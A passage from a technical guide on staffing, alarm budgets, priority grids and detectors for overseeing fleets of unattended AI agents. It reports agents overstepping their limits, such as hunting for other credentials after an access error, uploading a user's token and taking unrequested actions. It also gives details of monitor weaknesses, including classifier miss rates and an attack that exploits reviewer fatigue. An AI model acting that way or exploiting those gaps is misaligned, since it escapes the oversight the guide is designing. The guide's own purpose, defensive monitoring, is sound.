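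Google also limits each person's time on call to 25 percent. With week-long shifts, a single site needs at least eight engineers if two are on duty at once, or four if one is. On-call time also has a lower limit, because engineers who are on call less than once or twice a quarter lose touch with the systems and may discover what they have forgotten only during an incident.

### Why waiting grows so quickly

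For people who handle alarms while awake, the budget starts from their load, which is the share of their time that alarms take up:

load = alarms per hour × hours to handle each one

A load of 100 percent leads to very long waits because alarms arrive irregularly. Unfinished work from a busy hour carries over, and the overseer can't clear it with time that went unused in an earlier quiet hour.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose alarms arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and each takes an average time S, with enough variation that the one in progress still has about S to go whenever a new one arrives. If a new alarm finds L others ahead of it on average, it waits W = L × S. By a general rule of queueing known as Little's law, L equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an alarm spends in the system, which is W + S. Multiplying the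 arrival rate by S gives the load, u, so W = u × (W + S). Rearranging gives:

W = S × u / (1 − u)

For items that take 12 minutes each, the waits are as follows.

| Items per hour | Load | Average wait before anyone starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 3.5 | 70% | 28 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 4.5 | 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 4.75 | 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |

Going from 3.5 items an hour to 4.5 makes the wait almost four times as long. The waits would be half as long if every item took exactly 12 minutes, but agents that share a fault send their alarms in clumps, which makes the waits longer.

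Handling time affects the average wait more than the number of items does, because it enters the formula twice. At two items an hour and 12 minutes each, the load is 40 percent and the average wait is 8 minutes. Doubling the handling time to 24 minutes raises the load to 80 percent and the average wait to 96 minutes.

The formula wrongly assumes that people work equally well at any load. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Those operators supervised vehicles, so the figure is only a guide for people who read transcripts, but the waits in the table are reason enough to stay below 70 percent.

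### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have approached the same problem from the other side, by asking how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and on the interaction time (IT) that a person needs to set it right:

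fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

An agent that works for 110 minutes and then needs ten minutes of a person's time has a fan-out of 12. Each agent takes up a twelfth of that person's time, so 12 agents bring the load to 100 percent, where the waiting formula no longer works. The fan-out is therefore an upper limit. Keeping the load under 70 percent would allow only eight agents.

Olsen and Goodrich point out other difficulties. A designer can raise the neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which has no benefit. More autonomy can also make each interaction longer. Interaction gets harder as the number of robots grows because the person has more to remember. People who do not trust a robot step in sooner than they need to.

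Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting (WT) for a person to attend to it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT has two parts, the time before the person notices a problem and the time when they know about it but are busy with another vehicle. If the agent in the example waits ten minutes for attention, its fan-out drops from 12 to 6.5.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, with one of four levels of automation. On average, a drone waited 264 seconds for the person to notice its problem and 35 seconds in the queue, and dealing with it took 82 seconds. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, in which the software acted unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. It was largest for a version that suggested ways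 to relieve future busy periods. People using that version became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

The percentages are imprecise because there were only three people at each level of automation. But the delay from failing to notice was so much longer than the other delays that a team would probably gain more from reliable alarms than from faster reviewers.

Waymo's driverless taxi service provides a real ratio to compare with the formula. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. At that fan-out, the assistants can give each vehicle at most 84 seconds of help an hour, or just under a minute if they are to stay below 70 percent busy. Some of the fleet will be parked at any moment, which leaves more time for the rest. Seventy assistants around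 the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 1.8 minutes per ride when divided among 400,000 weekly rides.

Those limits seem plausible for a car that asks an occasional short question, but outsiders cannot test them. Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A high ratio is also not very reassuring if quick answers are sometimes wrong. The same investigation cites a case in which a Waymo vehicle relied on an assistant's incorrect information and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

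Waymo's assistants also don't watch the vehicles but answer requests from the driving software, so the ratio covers only problems the software detects. The ratio works only while requests are spread out, and during a blackout they came close together and caused a backlog. If the hypothetical team's 500 runs all happened at once, Waymo's ratio would require about 12 people, all awake. One overseer who sleeps at night is enough only if most problems can wait until morning.

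### When more review lets more danger through

In the formulas so far, the main harm from overload is a late answer, but a tired reviewer may also answer on time and get it wrong. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how such errors would affect a team that sends its reviewer too much.

Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult, and had an automatic guard score each one for risk. Actions above a cut-off score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, until it reached 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, it reached 20 percent at the 65th review. Turan then varied the cut-off score to see how many dangerous actions got through.

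| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When a reviewer tires, each harmless action sent for review uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later. Sending everything would be safest if the reviewer never tired. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review let the malicious one through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26 percent never let it through until there were about 100 harmless actions.

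Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The result follows largely from that assumption, so it shows what this kind of fatigue would do, not how fast real reviewers tire. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is consistent with such fatigue, but those testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect.

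Teams also shouldn't use 64 or 72 percent as a setting. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were ones a person ought to have seen, and the guard was poor at telling them from the rest. In ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the safest share would be far smaller. A team can still use the idea by measuring what its own reviewers catch at different alarm volumes, and cutting the volume if they do worse when it is higher.

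### The budget for the worked case

For the night, the hypothetical team adopts Google's ceiling of two pages. Each page covers one incident, however many runs it affects. With 500 runs, the ceiling allows one page per 250 runs. Two pages at 30 minutes each would take up one hour of an eight-hour night, so queueing hardly matters. The limit depends on the overseer's sleep and the next day's follow-up work. Most nights should have no pages. If the average rises above 0.7 a night, the team should fix whatever is causing the pages rather than accept the higher rate.

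For the day, each reviewer spends three hours on the review queue and 12 minutes on each item:

2 reviewers × 180 minutes / 12 minutes = 30 items a day

That is 6 percent of the runs. Both inputs are assumptions, which the team should replace with its own measurements after a few weeks. Three hours is well short of a full day because the reviewers also have to follow up on pages, fix the rules that produce poor alarms and do their other work, and they need some spare time for bad days. If they don't work weekends, their 150 items a week have to cover seven nights, so the allowance drops to about 21 a night.

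The reviewers have six hours between them each night, enough to read only 30 items. About 50 runs a night contain a blocked action, and reading all of those would take ten hours. Anything else the reviewers read, such as runs picked at random as a check, also counts toward the 30.

The budget is also very sensitive to handling time.

| Minutes per item | Items a day | Share of runs | Reviewer hours needed for 30 items |
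|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 12% | 3 |
| 12 | 30 | 6% | 6 |
| 24 | 15 | 3% | 12 |

Handling time could double without anyone deciding it should, for example because the agents start doing longer runs or a new kind of item arrives without enough context. If the team keeps sending 30 items a day, the reviewers could spend six hours a day on the queue, which is 75 percent of an eight-hour day. They could instead stay at three hours and fall behind by 15 items a day, which after ten days would leave 150 unread items, or another ten days' work. Or they could keep clearing 30 a day by spending half as long on each as it needs. That would be the hardest to spot because the queue would look under control, so the team should track the time spent per item as well as the number left over.

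Cutting the review time from 12 minutes to six would have the same effect as hiring two more reviewers. Hurrying reviewers would defeat the purpose of review, but they probably spend a good part of the 12 minutes finding the relevant step in a transcript of 200 tool calls. Opening the transcript at that step could save much of that time.

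## Choosing which events raise an alarm and ranking them

The hypothetical team can handle only two pages a night and 30 review items a day, so it has to reject most of the alarms its 500 runs could raise. Industrial plants make these choices through rationalization, in which a small group asks the same questions about every proposed alarm and records its reasons. The group then ranks the alarms it accepts, so that a person who receives several at once knows which to handle first.

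### Four questions for every proposed alarm

In Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, Nicholas Sands and Todd Stauffer, who sit on ISA's alarm committee, list three questions: whether the event is abnormal, whether the operator must act, and whether another alarm already indicates the same condition. In Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, Sands adds the question of whether the operator has enough time. An agent team can ask them in this order:

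1. Is the event abnormal?
2. Must a person act?
3. Can that person act in time?
4. Does another alarm already cover it?

Agents run into errors and retry all night, so many of their events are part of normal work. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), an engineering dissertation, repeats EEMUA 191's list of things that should not be alarms, which includes messages confirming that an operator's action worked. "The run finished" and "the retry succeeded" also confirm that something worked, so they belong in the log.

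Before creating an alarm, the team should write the response as an instruction, to find out whether a person must act. "Revoke the credential" is a response, but "Check the run" usually means that nobody has worked out what the alarm is for. Some guidance is less strict. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) counts purely mental work as a response. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that an alarm with no physical action attached may still help operators make better decisions as a situation develops. That is a fair reason to show the information to an operator who is already awake, but not to wake someone who could read it in the morning.

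The question about time compares how long the person has with how long they need. If the harm grows at a steady rate, the person has:

time available = (harm the team can accept − harm so far) / harm per minute

Suppose an agent is sending wrong emails to customers at ten a minute. The alarm goes off after 60 emails, and the team can correct at most 300 by hand, so the overseer has 24 minutes to stop the run. If waking up, reading the transcript and stopping the run can take 30 minutes, a page would come too late, and software has to stop the run instead.

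One company that Guy studied reassesses the plant's design if operators cannot respond within the time allowed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contains a similar rule for agents. If a harm is irreversible and larger than the organization will accept, detecting it afterwards is not enough. Either the agent must not have the permission, or the action must go through a separate path with its own authorization.

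Duplicate alarms are common because one fault can show up in several places. An expired credential may produce a failed tool call, a string of denials, a failed run and a missing report, all of which need the same repair. The team should keep the alarm closest to the cause and log the rest. Industrial plants also get duplicate alarms. According to Sands and Stauffer, many control systems let engineers set five or more alarm conditions on one measurement, when one may be enough.

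### Recording the decision

For each alarm that passes, Sands and Stauffer recommend recording the reason for it, the consequence of ignoring it, the expected action, the time to respond, the priority and the limit that triggers it. A record for one agent alarm might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An agent used a credential that its task did not include |
| Likely cause | The agent met an access error and tried a key it found in a configuration file |
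| Consequence | The agent may have read or changed systems that nobody meant it to reach |
| Response | Confirm that the run has stopped, decide whether to revoke the credential, and list what the agent did with it |
| Time limit | One hour |
| Priority | High |

A record like this makes it easier to remove the alarm later. Sands and Stauffer write that many plant teams are afraid to delete an old alarm because they assume somebody had a reason for it. They are sometimes right to hesitate. The Energy Institute describes an organization that removed or reclassified alarms on the advice of experienced operators. A later risk assessment found that the site's protection depended on some of those alarms, and the organization had to restore them.

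For this reason, the Energy Institute wants an operator, an engineer who knows the alarm system and a safety specialist to do the review together. The hypothetical team's equivalents are the person on call, someone who maintains the agents and their automatic checks, and someone who knows the systems the agents can reach.

### Eight agent events

The table applies the questions to eight events that most teams will meet. The last column gives the circumstances in which the answer changes.

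| Event | Where it goes | Reason | When to page instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run | Automatic retry, then the review queue | The run has stopped, so it is doing no further harm | It stopped partway through a change to a live system |
| Run that did not start | Automatic restart, then the review queue | The work is late, but nothing has changed | Something important before morning depends on it |
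| Blocked destructive command | Log, or the review queue if the target was outside the agent's workspace | The block prevented the harm | Nobody can confirm that the block held |
| Spending above a limit | Automatic pause, then the review queue | Software can stop the spending sooner than a person can | Spending continues after the pause |
| Use of a credential outside the task | Page | The agent may have reached other systems, and a person must decide whether to revoke the credential | Always |
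| Repeated denials | Automatic stop, then the review queue | The agent may be trying to get around a block, but it cannot continue once it has stopped | The agent got through by another route, or the stop failed |
| Low confidence in an output | Log, with a warning attached to the output | No harm can follow until somebody uses the output | Never |
| Request for clarification | Review queue | The agent is behaving as intended, and the run can wait | Never |

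Only the credential event always pages someone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met an access error and, instead of asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other keys. If the automatic check blocks the search, a review item is enough. If the agent has already used a key, stopping the run may not end the problem. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, where the token would have remained after the agent stopped. Automatically revoking a credential is also risky because other services may depend on it.

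The software can deal with repeated denials before a person does, even though they look more alarming. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and reaches its limit on denials, it ends the process. The reviewers can then wait until morning to work out why the agent kept trying.

Some published rules would escalate many more of these events. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building agents, recommends that an agent escalate to a person under this rule:

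escalate if chance of success < threshold, or the action is irreversible, or cost > spending limit

The rule suits approval requests, its intended purpose, because it determines when an agent should pause. It is unsuitable for deciding whom to wake because it does not account for how soon the harm would occur or whether something has already prevented it. Any one of its conditions is also enough to trigger it, so if one run in ten met at least one, the hypothetical team would have 50 escalations a night.

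A request for clarification is a prompt, like an approval request, so it does not justify paging someone. If the same question keeps recurring, the team should add the answer to the stored instructions.

Before adopting the table, the team should count the items it would produce. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests replaying the past month's or year's alarms with the proposed changes applied. If 5 percent of the 500 runs failed each night and every failure became a review item, failures alone would fill 25 of the 30 places. The automatic retry is meant to remove temporary failures, and reviewers can treat failures that share a cause as one item.

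### Ranking by consequence and time

According to ABB's slides, IEC defines an alarm's priority as its relative importance, which depends on how serious the consequences are and how long the operator has to respond. Priority shows people which alarm to deal with first, but the Energy Institute points out that it does not show which ones they can ignore. If nobody ever needs to read the lowest-ranked items, they should go in the log.

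The Energy Institute summarizes four ways to set priority from EEMUA 191. A team can multiply a score for the hazard by a score for the time left, add up the safety, environmental and financial consequences in common units, take the worst of those consequences, or follow a flowchart of questions. Multiplication is the easiest to automate but can give odd results. On two scales from 1 to 5, a trivial problem that needs attention within minutes (1 × 5) ranks the same as a disaster that is a week away (5 × 1).

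A grid avoids this because the team chooses the priority in each cell. In a 2022 technical bulletin, the US National Institutes of Health calls a grid of consequence against available time the most common method of rationalization.

For agents, consequence depends mainly on reversibility, which is how completely and easily somebody could undo the action, and reach, which is how far the effects extend beyond the agent's own workspace. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for themselves, has three levels for each. Adapted from whole agents to single events, these levels might read as follows.

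| Consequence | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Somebody can undo it completely within minutes | The agent's own workspace |
| Serious | Somebody can undo part of it, or all of it with hours of work | Other people's work inside the company |
| Severe | Nobody can undo it | Customers, the public, or systems the whole company depends on |

An event takes the worse of its two ratings. The team should rate the specific action, because the tool's name reveals little about the risk. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when small models should hand work to larger ones, illustrates this with its risk tiers. Drafting an email is a low-impact change that the user can reverse, while sending it to someone outside the company belongs a tier higher. Deleting a filtered set of records may also rank lower than running the same command without the filter.

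The time available to respond depends largely on how quickly the harm grows if nobody intervenes. ARC distinguishes isolated actions, chains in which one step can set off others, and continuous feedback loops. A wrong edit to one document is as easy to correct at 9 a.m. as at 3 a.m., but if an agent writes faulty data into a table that other agents read, the error could affect dozens of runs in those six hours.

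The consequence and the time then determine the priority. High-priority events trigger a page. Medium-priority events go to the top of the review queue, with low-priority ones below them. Review items are not strictly alarms, but reviewers need an order to read them in.

| Consequence | A person must act before morning | A person must act during the next working day | It can wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|
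| Severe | High | Medium | Medium |
| Serious | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor | Low | Low | Log |

The bottom left cell covers events that would do minor harm before morning. The team deliberately accepts that harm rather than wake the overseer.

An automatic hold can move an event from the left column to the middle one. Suppose an agent has scheduled the deletion of shared training data for 2 a.m. and the alarm goes off at 1:15. Nobody could restore the data, and the overseer has only 45 minutes to stop the deletion, so the priority is high. If the software freezes the deletion when it raises the alarm, the data is safe and only the agent's work is delayed. Deleting the data would still be severe, but the reviewers can decide in the morning, so the priority drops to medium.

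Holds can save a large share of the alarm budget. If ten events a week ranked high and a hold were safe for eight of them, the average would fall from about 1.4 pages a night to 0.3, below the team's limit of 0.7. A page is still necessary if the harm continues outside the run, as with an exposed credential, if pausing itself does damage, or if the software cannot confirm that the hold worked.

### How many alarms should have high priority

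The usual target is for 80 percent of alarms to be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. The Energy Institute's 2011 figures show 25, 40 and 35 percent in practice. The difference is even larger in absolute numbers, because plants also have far more alarms than they should.

| | Alarms a day | Low | Medium | High | High-priority alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 144 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 7 |
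| Found in oil and gas | 1,200 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 420 |

An operator who gets 420 high-priority alarms a day gets one about every three and a half minutes. The Energy Institute gives the same 25/40/35 split for all four of its industry groups, which suggests one overall estimate rather than four separate measurements. But Guy found a similar pattern in plant data from 2016, where high-priority alarms averaged 25 to 30 percent of all alarms, five to six times the recommended share.

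The split can describe either the alarms a team has set up or the alarms that occur, and the two can differ widely. A team might give high priority to two of its 40 alarm rules, or 5 percent, and find that those two produce a third of its alarms. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate applies the split to alarms that occur and wants each priority to be about five times rarer than the one below it. An exact factor of five would give 81, 16 and 3 percent.

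Priorities tend to rise because people usually propose alarms one at a time, and each looks important when nobody compares it with the others. Someone who ranks an alarm too low may be blamed for an accident, while ranking it too high burdens whoever is on call. People also tend to rate the worst outcome they can imagine instead of the likely one. Another cause, according to the IChemE Safety Centre, is that plants without a clear alarm philosophy often give similar priorities to the alarm for a fault and the alarms for its effects.

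The grid for agents also inflates severity somewhat, because each event takes the worse of its two ratings. A typo on a public web page would count as severe because of its wide reach, although anyone could fix it in a minute. The team needs written exceptions for cases like this.

A reviewer can check for inflated priorities by taking the last 20 high-priority alarms and asking what would have happened if nobody had responded until morning. If most of them could have waited without much harm, the priorities are too high. Another sign of inflation is that the people on call answer high-priority alarms no faster than other alarms. The reviewer should also look for records with a high priority and no time limit, since urgency is supposed to be half the basis for the priority.

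If the overall split of alarms between priorities is wrong, correcting the worst alarms one by one is not enough. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that this can even do harm, because priorities only have meaning relative to each other, and recommends a full rationalization. It also says the priorities may be right and the plant grossly unsafe. If an honest review of an agent fleet leaves many high-priority alarms, the agents probably have more access than they should, and the team should remove some of it.

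### Whether the split suits two pages a night

At the highest acceptable average of 0.7 pages a night, the hypothetical team would get 21 pages in a 30-night month. Its reviewers can read about 640 items in that time, so pages would make up about 3 percent of the total. The recommended split seems to fit the team quite well only if the calculation uses the ceiling of two pages, which would be 6 percent of the total when added to 30 review items.

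Percentages also mean very little on a single night. Pages make up 9 percent of the total on a night with one page and ten review items, and zero percent on a night with no pages, but neither figure shows a problem. A team with too many pages could even lower the percentage by adding low-priority items to the queue.

The split was designed for a control room, where every alarm reaches the same operator and less important alarms can hide more important ones. The team's pages and review items reach different people at different times, so the team should set a limit on the number of pages and use the split only within the review queue. At the recommended ratio of 80 low to 15 medium, about five of the 30 review items would go at the top and the other 25 below them.

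OpenAI's published figures suggest that serious events can be rare. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, so a team with 500 runs a night might see at most one every 20 nights.

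OpenAI's monitor checks for signs that a model is pursuing something other than what its users want, so its figures exclude ordinary failures, overspending and late work. Judging by those figures, a team may go months without a top-priority alarm. Such a team should occasionally send a test event to make sure the alarm would reach somebody.

### When people disagree about what is risky

The grid gives consistent priorities only if people rate the same event the same way. Turan tested this with the 125 coding-agent actions from the simulation of tired reviewers. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and each labelled every action as safe, needing approval, or needing to be blocked.

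Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The proportions in Turan's own labels imply that chance alone would produce roughly 35 percent agreement. If so, a kappa of 0.52 means two reviewers chose the same label about 69 percent of the time.

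The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they differed on at least 42, a third of the set. The cautious reviewer would have sent 80 actions to a person and the pragmatic one 38, so a team's review queue could double in length depending on who wrote the rules.

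Real reviewers might well agree more than the personas did. Turan built in some of the disagreement by giving the personas different attitudes to risk, and chose mostly difficult actions. But real people also differ in what they know about the systems involved, which could lower their agreement. Turan treats 0.52 as an estimate, not as the limit of human agreement.

Written rules should help by giving reviewers a fact to check instead of a judgment to make. Turan's set includes a command that deletes a folder of downloaded packages, which looks dangerous but is harmless because anyone can download them again. It also includes a command that discards work the user has not saved elsewhere. Reviewers may disagree about whether these commands are "risky", but they are much less likely to disagree about whether the deleted material exists anywhere else.

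Anthropic's rules for auto mode are a useful model. They consist of more than twenty default rules about what to block, followed by narrow exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists. The automatic check applies the rules, then the exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorized the action. It helps to assess authorization separately from danger, because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which did not clearly cover overwriting the branch's history.

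Examples help people apply the rules in the same way. *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, from the engineering consultancy E2G, recommends that the team first rank some representative alarms together to learn the grid and check that its results make sense. It also suggests fixed rules for some classes of alarm, such as giving the highest priority to anything immediately dangerous to life. According to the International Society of Automation's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, the chemical company Solvay based its grid on its existing risk documents so that its alarm reviews and hazard studies would judge consequences in the same way.

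None of these sources measured agreement before and after the rules, but a team can. The two reviewers each label 50 past events alone, discuss their disagreements, add a rule or example for each, and then label 50 new events. With so few events, kappa is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so the list of disagreements will be more useful than the score.

Some disagreements will remain because people accept different amounts of risk. Two reviewers may agree on every fact about an agent that deploys code to a test server and still disagree about whether anyone needs to look at the deployment. More examples will not settle that, so whoever is responsible for the agents has to decide, taking the alarm budget into account, and write the decision into the rules.

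## Setting detectors and thresholds

Once a team has decided which events should trigger an alarm, software has to find them among 100,000 actions a night. Any detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Most detectors have a threshold, and changing it lowers one of these rates but raises the other. Because nearly everything an agent does is harmless, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more flags than two reviewers can read.

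### Rules, statistical limits and classifiers

A fixed rule checks for something exact, such as a deletion outside the agent's workspace or spending above $20 in one run. It produces the same result each time it checks the same action, and anyone who reads it can predict what it will flag. *Parallax* (2026), which tests a layered check on agents' actions, reports that its fixed rules flagged none of 50 legitimate actions. With only 50 actions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6 percent, or 6,000 flags a night for the hypothetical team.

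Rules make errors when the facts they depend on are not in machine-readable form. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines 22 test runs in which its checks raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorized the recipient of a message or payment in ordinary prose, but the list of approved recipients did not reflect this. The other seven came from ambiguous policies. For example, one rule required an agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company, and it flagged an agent that had not opened the file it shared, even though the user had named that file.

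A statistical limit compares a measurement with its usual range. Suppose a nightly job averages 200 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 20. A limit of three standard deviations would flag a run with more than 260 calls or fewer than 140. This can catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a job that finishes after 12 calls because its data source was empty. It would miss a single deletion of the wrong table in a run of ordinary length.

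Statistical limits also flag healthy runs. If a measurement follows a bell curve, 0.27 percent of normal values fall outside three standard deviations. With five measurements on each of 500 runs, that is about seven flags a night, almost a quarter of the review budget. Costs and durations usually have a long upper tail, which adds more false flags. Setting the limit at the 99th percentile doesn't help, because it flags about five runs a night for each measurement even when nothing is wrong. It is better to also require a meaningful consequence, such as flagging a run only if its cost is both unusual for that job and above $20. The team should also avoid recalculating the range from recent nights without checking the trend, because if a job slowly gets worse, the limit will shift with it.

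A classifier is a model that classifies actions by their meaning, so it can catch an agent exceeding what the user asked for even if no rule describes the case. However, its mistakes are harder to predict. When *Parallax* applied a text classifier to every type of action, the system blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these errors, each with a confidence of 1.00. It had learned from examples of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text), which look different from ordinary emails and file operations. A language model that lacked context caused the other four.

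| Detector | Good at catching | Usually misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Known dangers with an exact form | Anything nobody wrote down | An exception that the rule can't read |
| Statistical limit | Unusual amounts, including too little activity | Harm in a run of normal size | A healthy but unusual run |
| Classifier | Actions that go beyond the request | Cases where authorization is unclear | Unfamiliar or ambiguous work |

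*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can perform it. A spending limit, for example, doesn't need a language model. Ordinary code can also look up facts for a classifier, which then has less to guess. Anthropic's software now checks whether a repository contains uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

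Some problems are visible only across many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for hours, taking steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run. For unattended work, a team probably needs both a quick check on each action and a slower check on each run.

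### Why most flags are false

Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode give an estimate of how many flags a classifier would produce. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and a miss rate of 17 percent on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Suppose 10 of the hypothetical team's 100,000 nightly actions are dangerous. The classifier would sort the 100,000 actions roughly as follows.

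| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,590 | 99,990 |
| Total | 408 | 99,592 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

precision = dangerous actions flagged / all actions flagged = 8 / 408 = about 2%

So 98 percent of the flags would be false, even though the classifier is right about 99.6 percent of harmless actions. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones ten thousand to one, so the 0.4 percent of harmless actions it flags by mistake far outnumber the dangerous actions it catches. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

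Catching all ten dangerous actions would raise precision to only 2.4 percent. To reach 50 percent, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.008 percent, or one false alarm per 12,000 harmless actions. Precision also depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are, which the team doesn't know.

| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
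| 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |

The number of dangerous actions can change suddenly. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks used to measure how often agents did things nobody had asked for. Removing one explicit statement of what the agent was authorized to do raised the rate for Claude Code from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. Most unrequested actions are not dangerous, but shortening a prompt template could change the team's alarm load even if nobody changes the detector.

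The team's reviewers can read 30 items a day, but reading all 408 flags at 12 minutes each would take about 82 hours. If they picked 30 of the flags at random, they would find a dangerous action on fewer than half of all days. The classifier has also blocked every action it flagged. The two dangerous actions that went ahead are among the 99,592 it did not flag.

Other assumptions give fewer false flags, but still too many. Some calls, such as reading and searching files, skip the classifier. If the 0.4 percent applied to only half of the team's calls, there would still be 200 false flags. Grouping flags by run also lowers the count, but if the flags fell at random, about 275 runs (55 percent) would contain at least one. Gusto's figures suggest far fewer, 50 runs, perhaps because its sessions are shorter than 200 calls or its refusals cluster in a few difficult ones. Even 50 runs is too many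 for the review queue.

Software therefore has to handle most flags. In auto mode, it tells the agent why an action was refused and instructs it to find a safer way to do the job without working around the block. Anthropic says a false positive then usually leads to one retry. For the hypothetical team, 400 automatic retries replace 80 hours of reading, and a limit on repeated refusals stops any agent that keeps attempting blocked actions. A person needs to see only unresolved cases, such as a run that could not finish, a block that may have failed, or a flag that a further check rates as serious.

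### Filtering in two stages

The 0.4 percent figure comes from two checks. A fast filter, told to "err on the side of blocking", reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and answers yes or no. If it flags an action, a slower check reads the same material and reasons through it before deciding. The two checks differ only in their last instruction. Anthropic measured the fast filter alone and then the full pipeline.

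| | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on real traffic (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real actions beyond the request (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to leak data (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| False flags a night for the worked case | 8,500 | 400 |
| Dangerous actions caught out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Misses have to rise, or at best stay the same, because the slower check sees only what the fast filter flagged. It can clear a flag but never add one. The rates multiply:

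share caught = 93.4% × 89% = 83%

false-positive rate = 8.5% × 4.7% = 0.4%

The slower check removes about 95 percent of the false flags and 11 percent of the correct ones. In the worked case, it prevents 8,100 needless refusals a night and lets through one more dangerous action. Without it, each run would have an average of 17 false refusals and many would never finish, so the slower check makes sense for ordinary work. It makes sense less clearly for irreversible actions. If only 500 of the team's nightly actions were irreversible, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 43 of them, and the team might accept that to catch more of the dangerous ones.

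The miss rates on real actions are imprecise because they come from only 52 actions. The 17 percent rate represents nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The increase from 6.6 percent represents only five or six actions. The synthetic tests are better evidence that the slower check raises misses, because they included 1,000 attempts and the miss rate roughly tripled there too. The real miss rate may also be higher, because the sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

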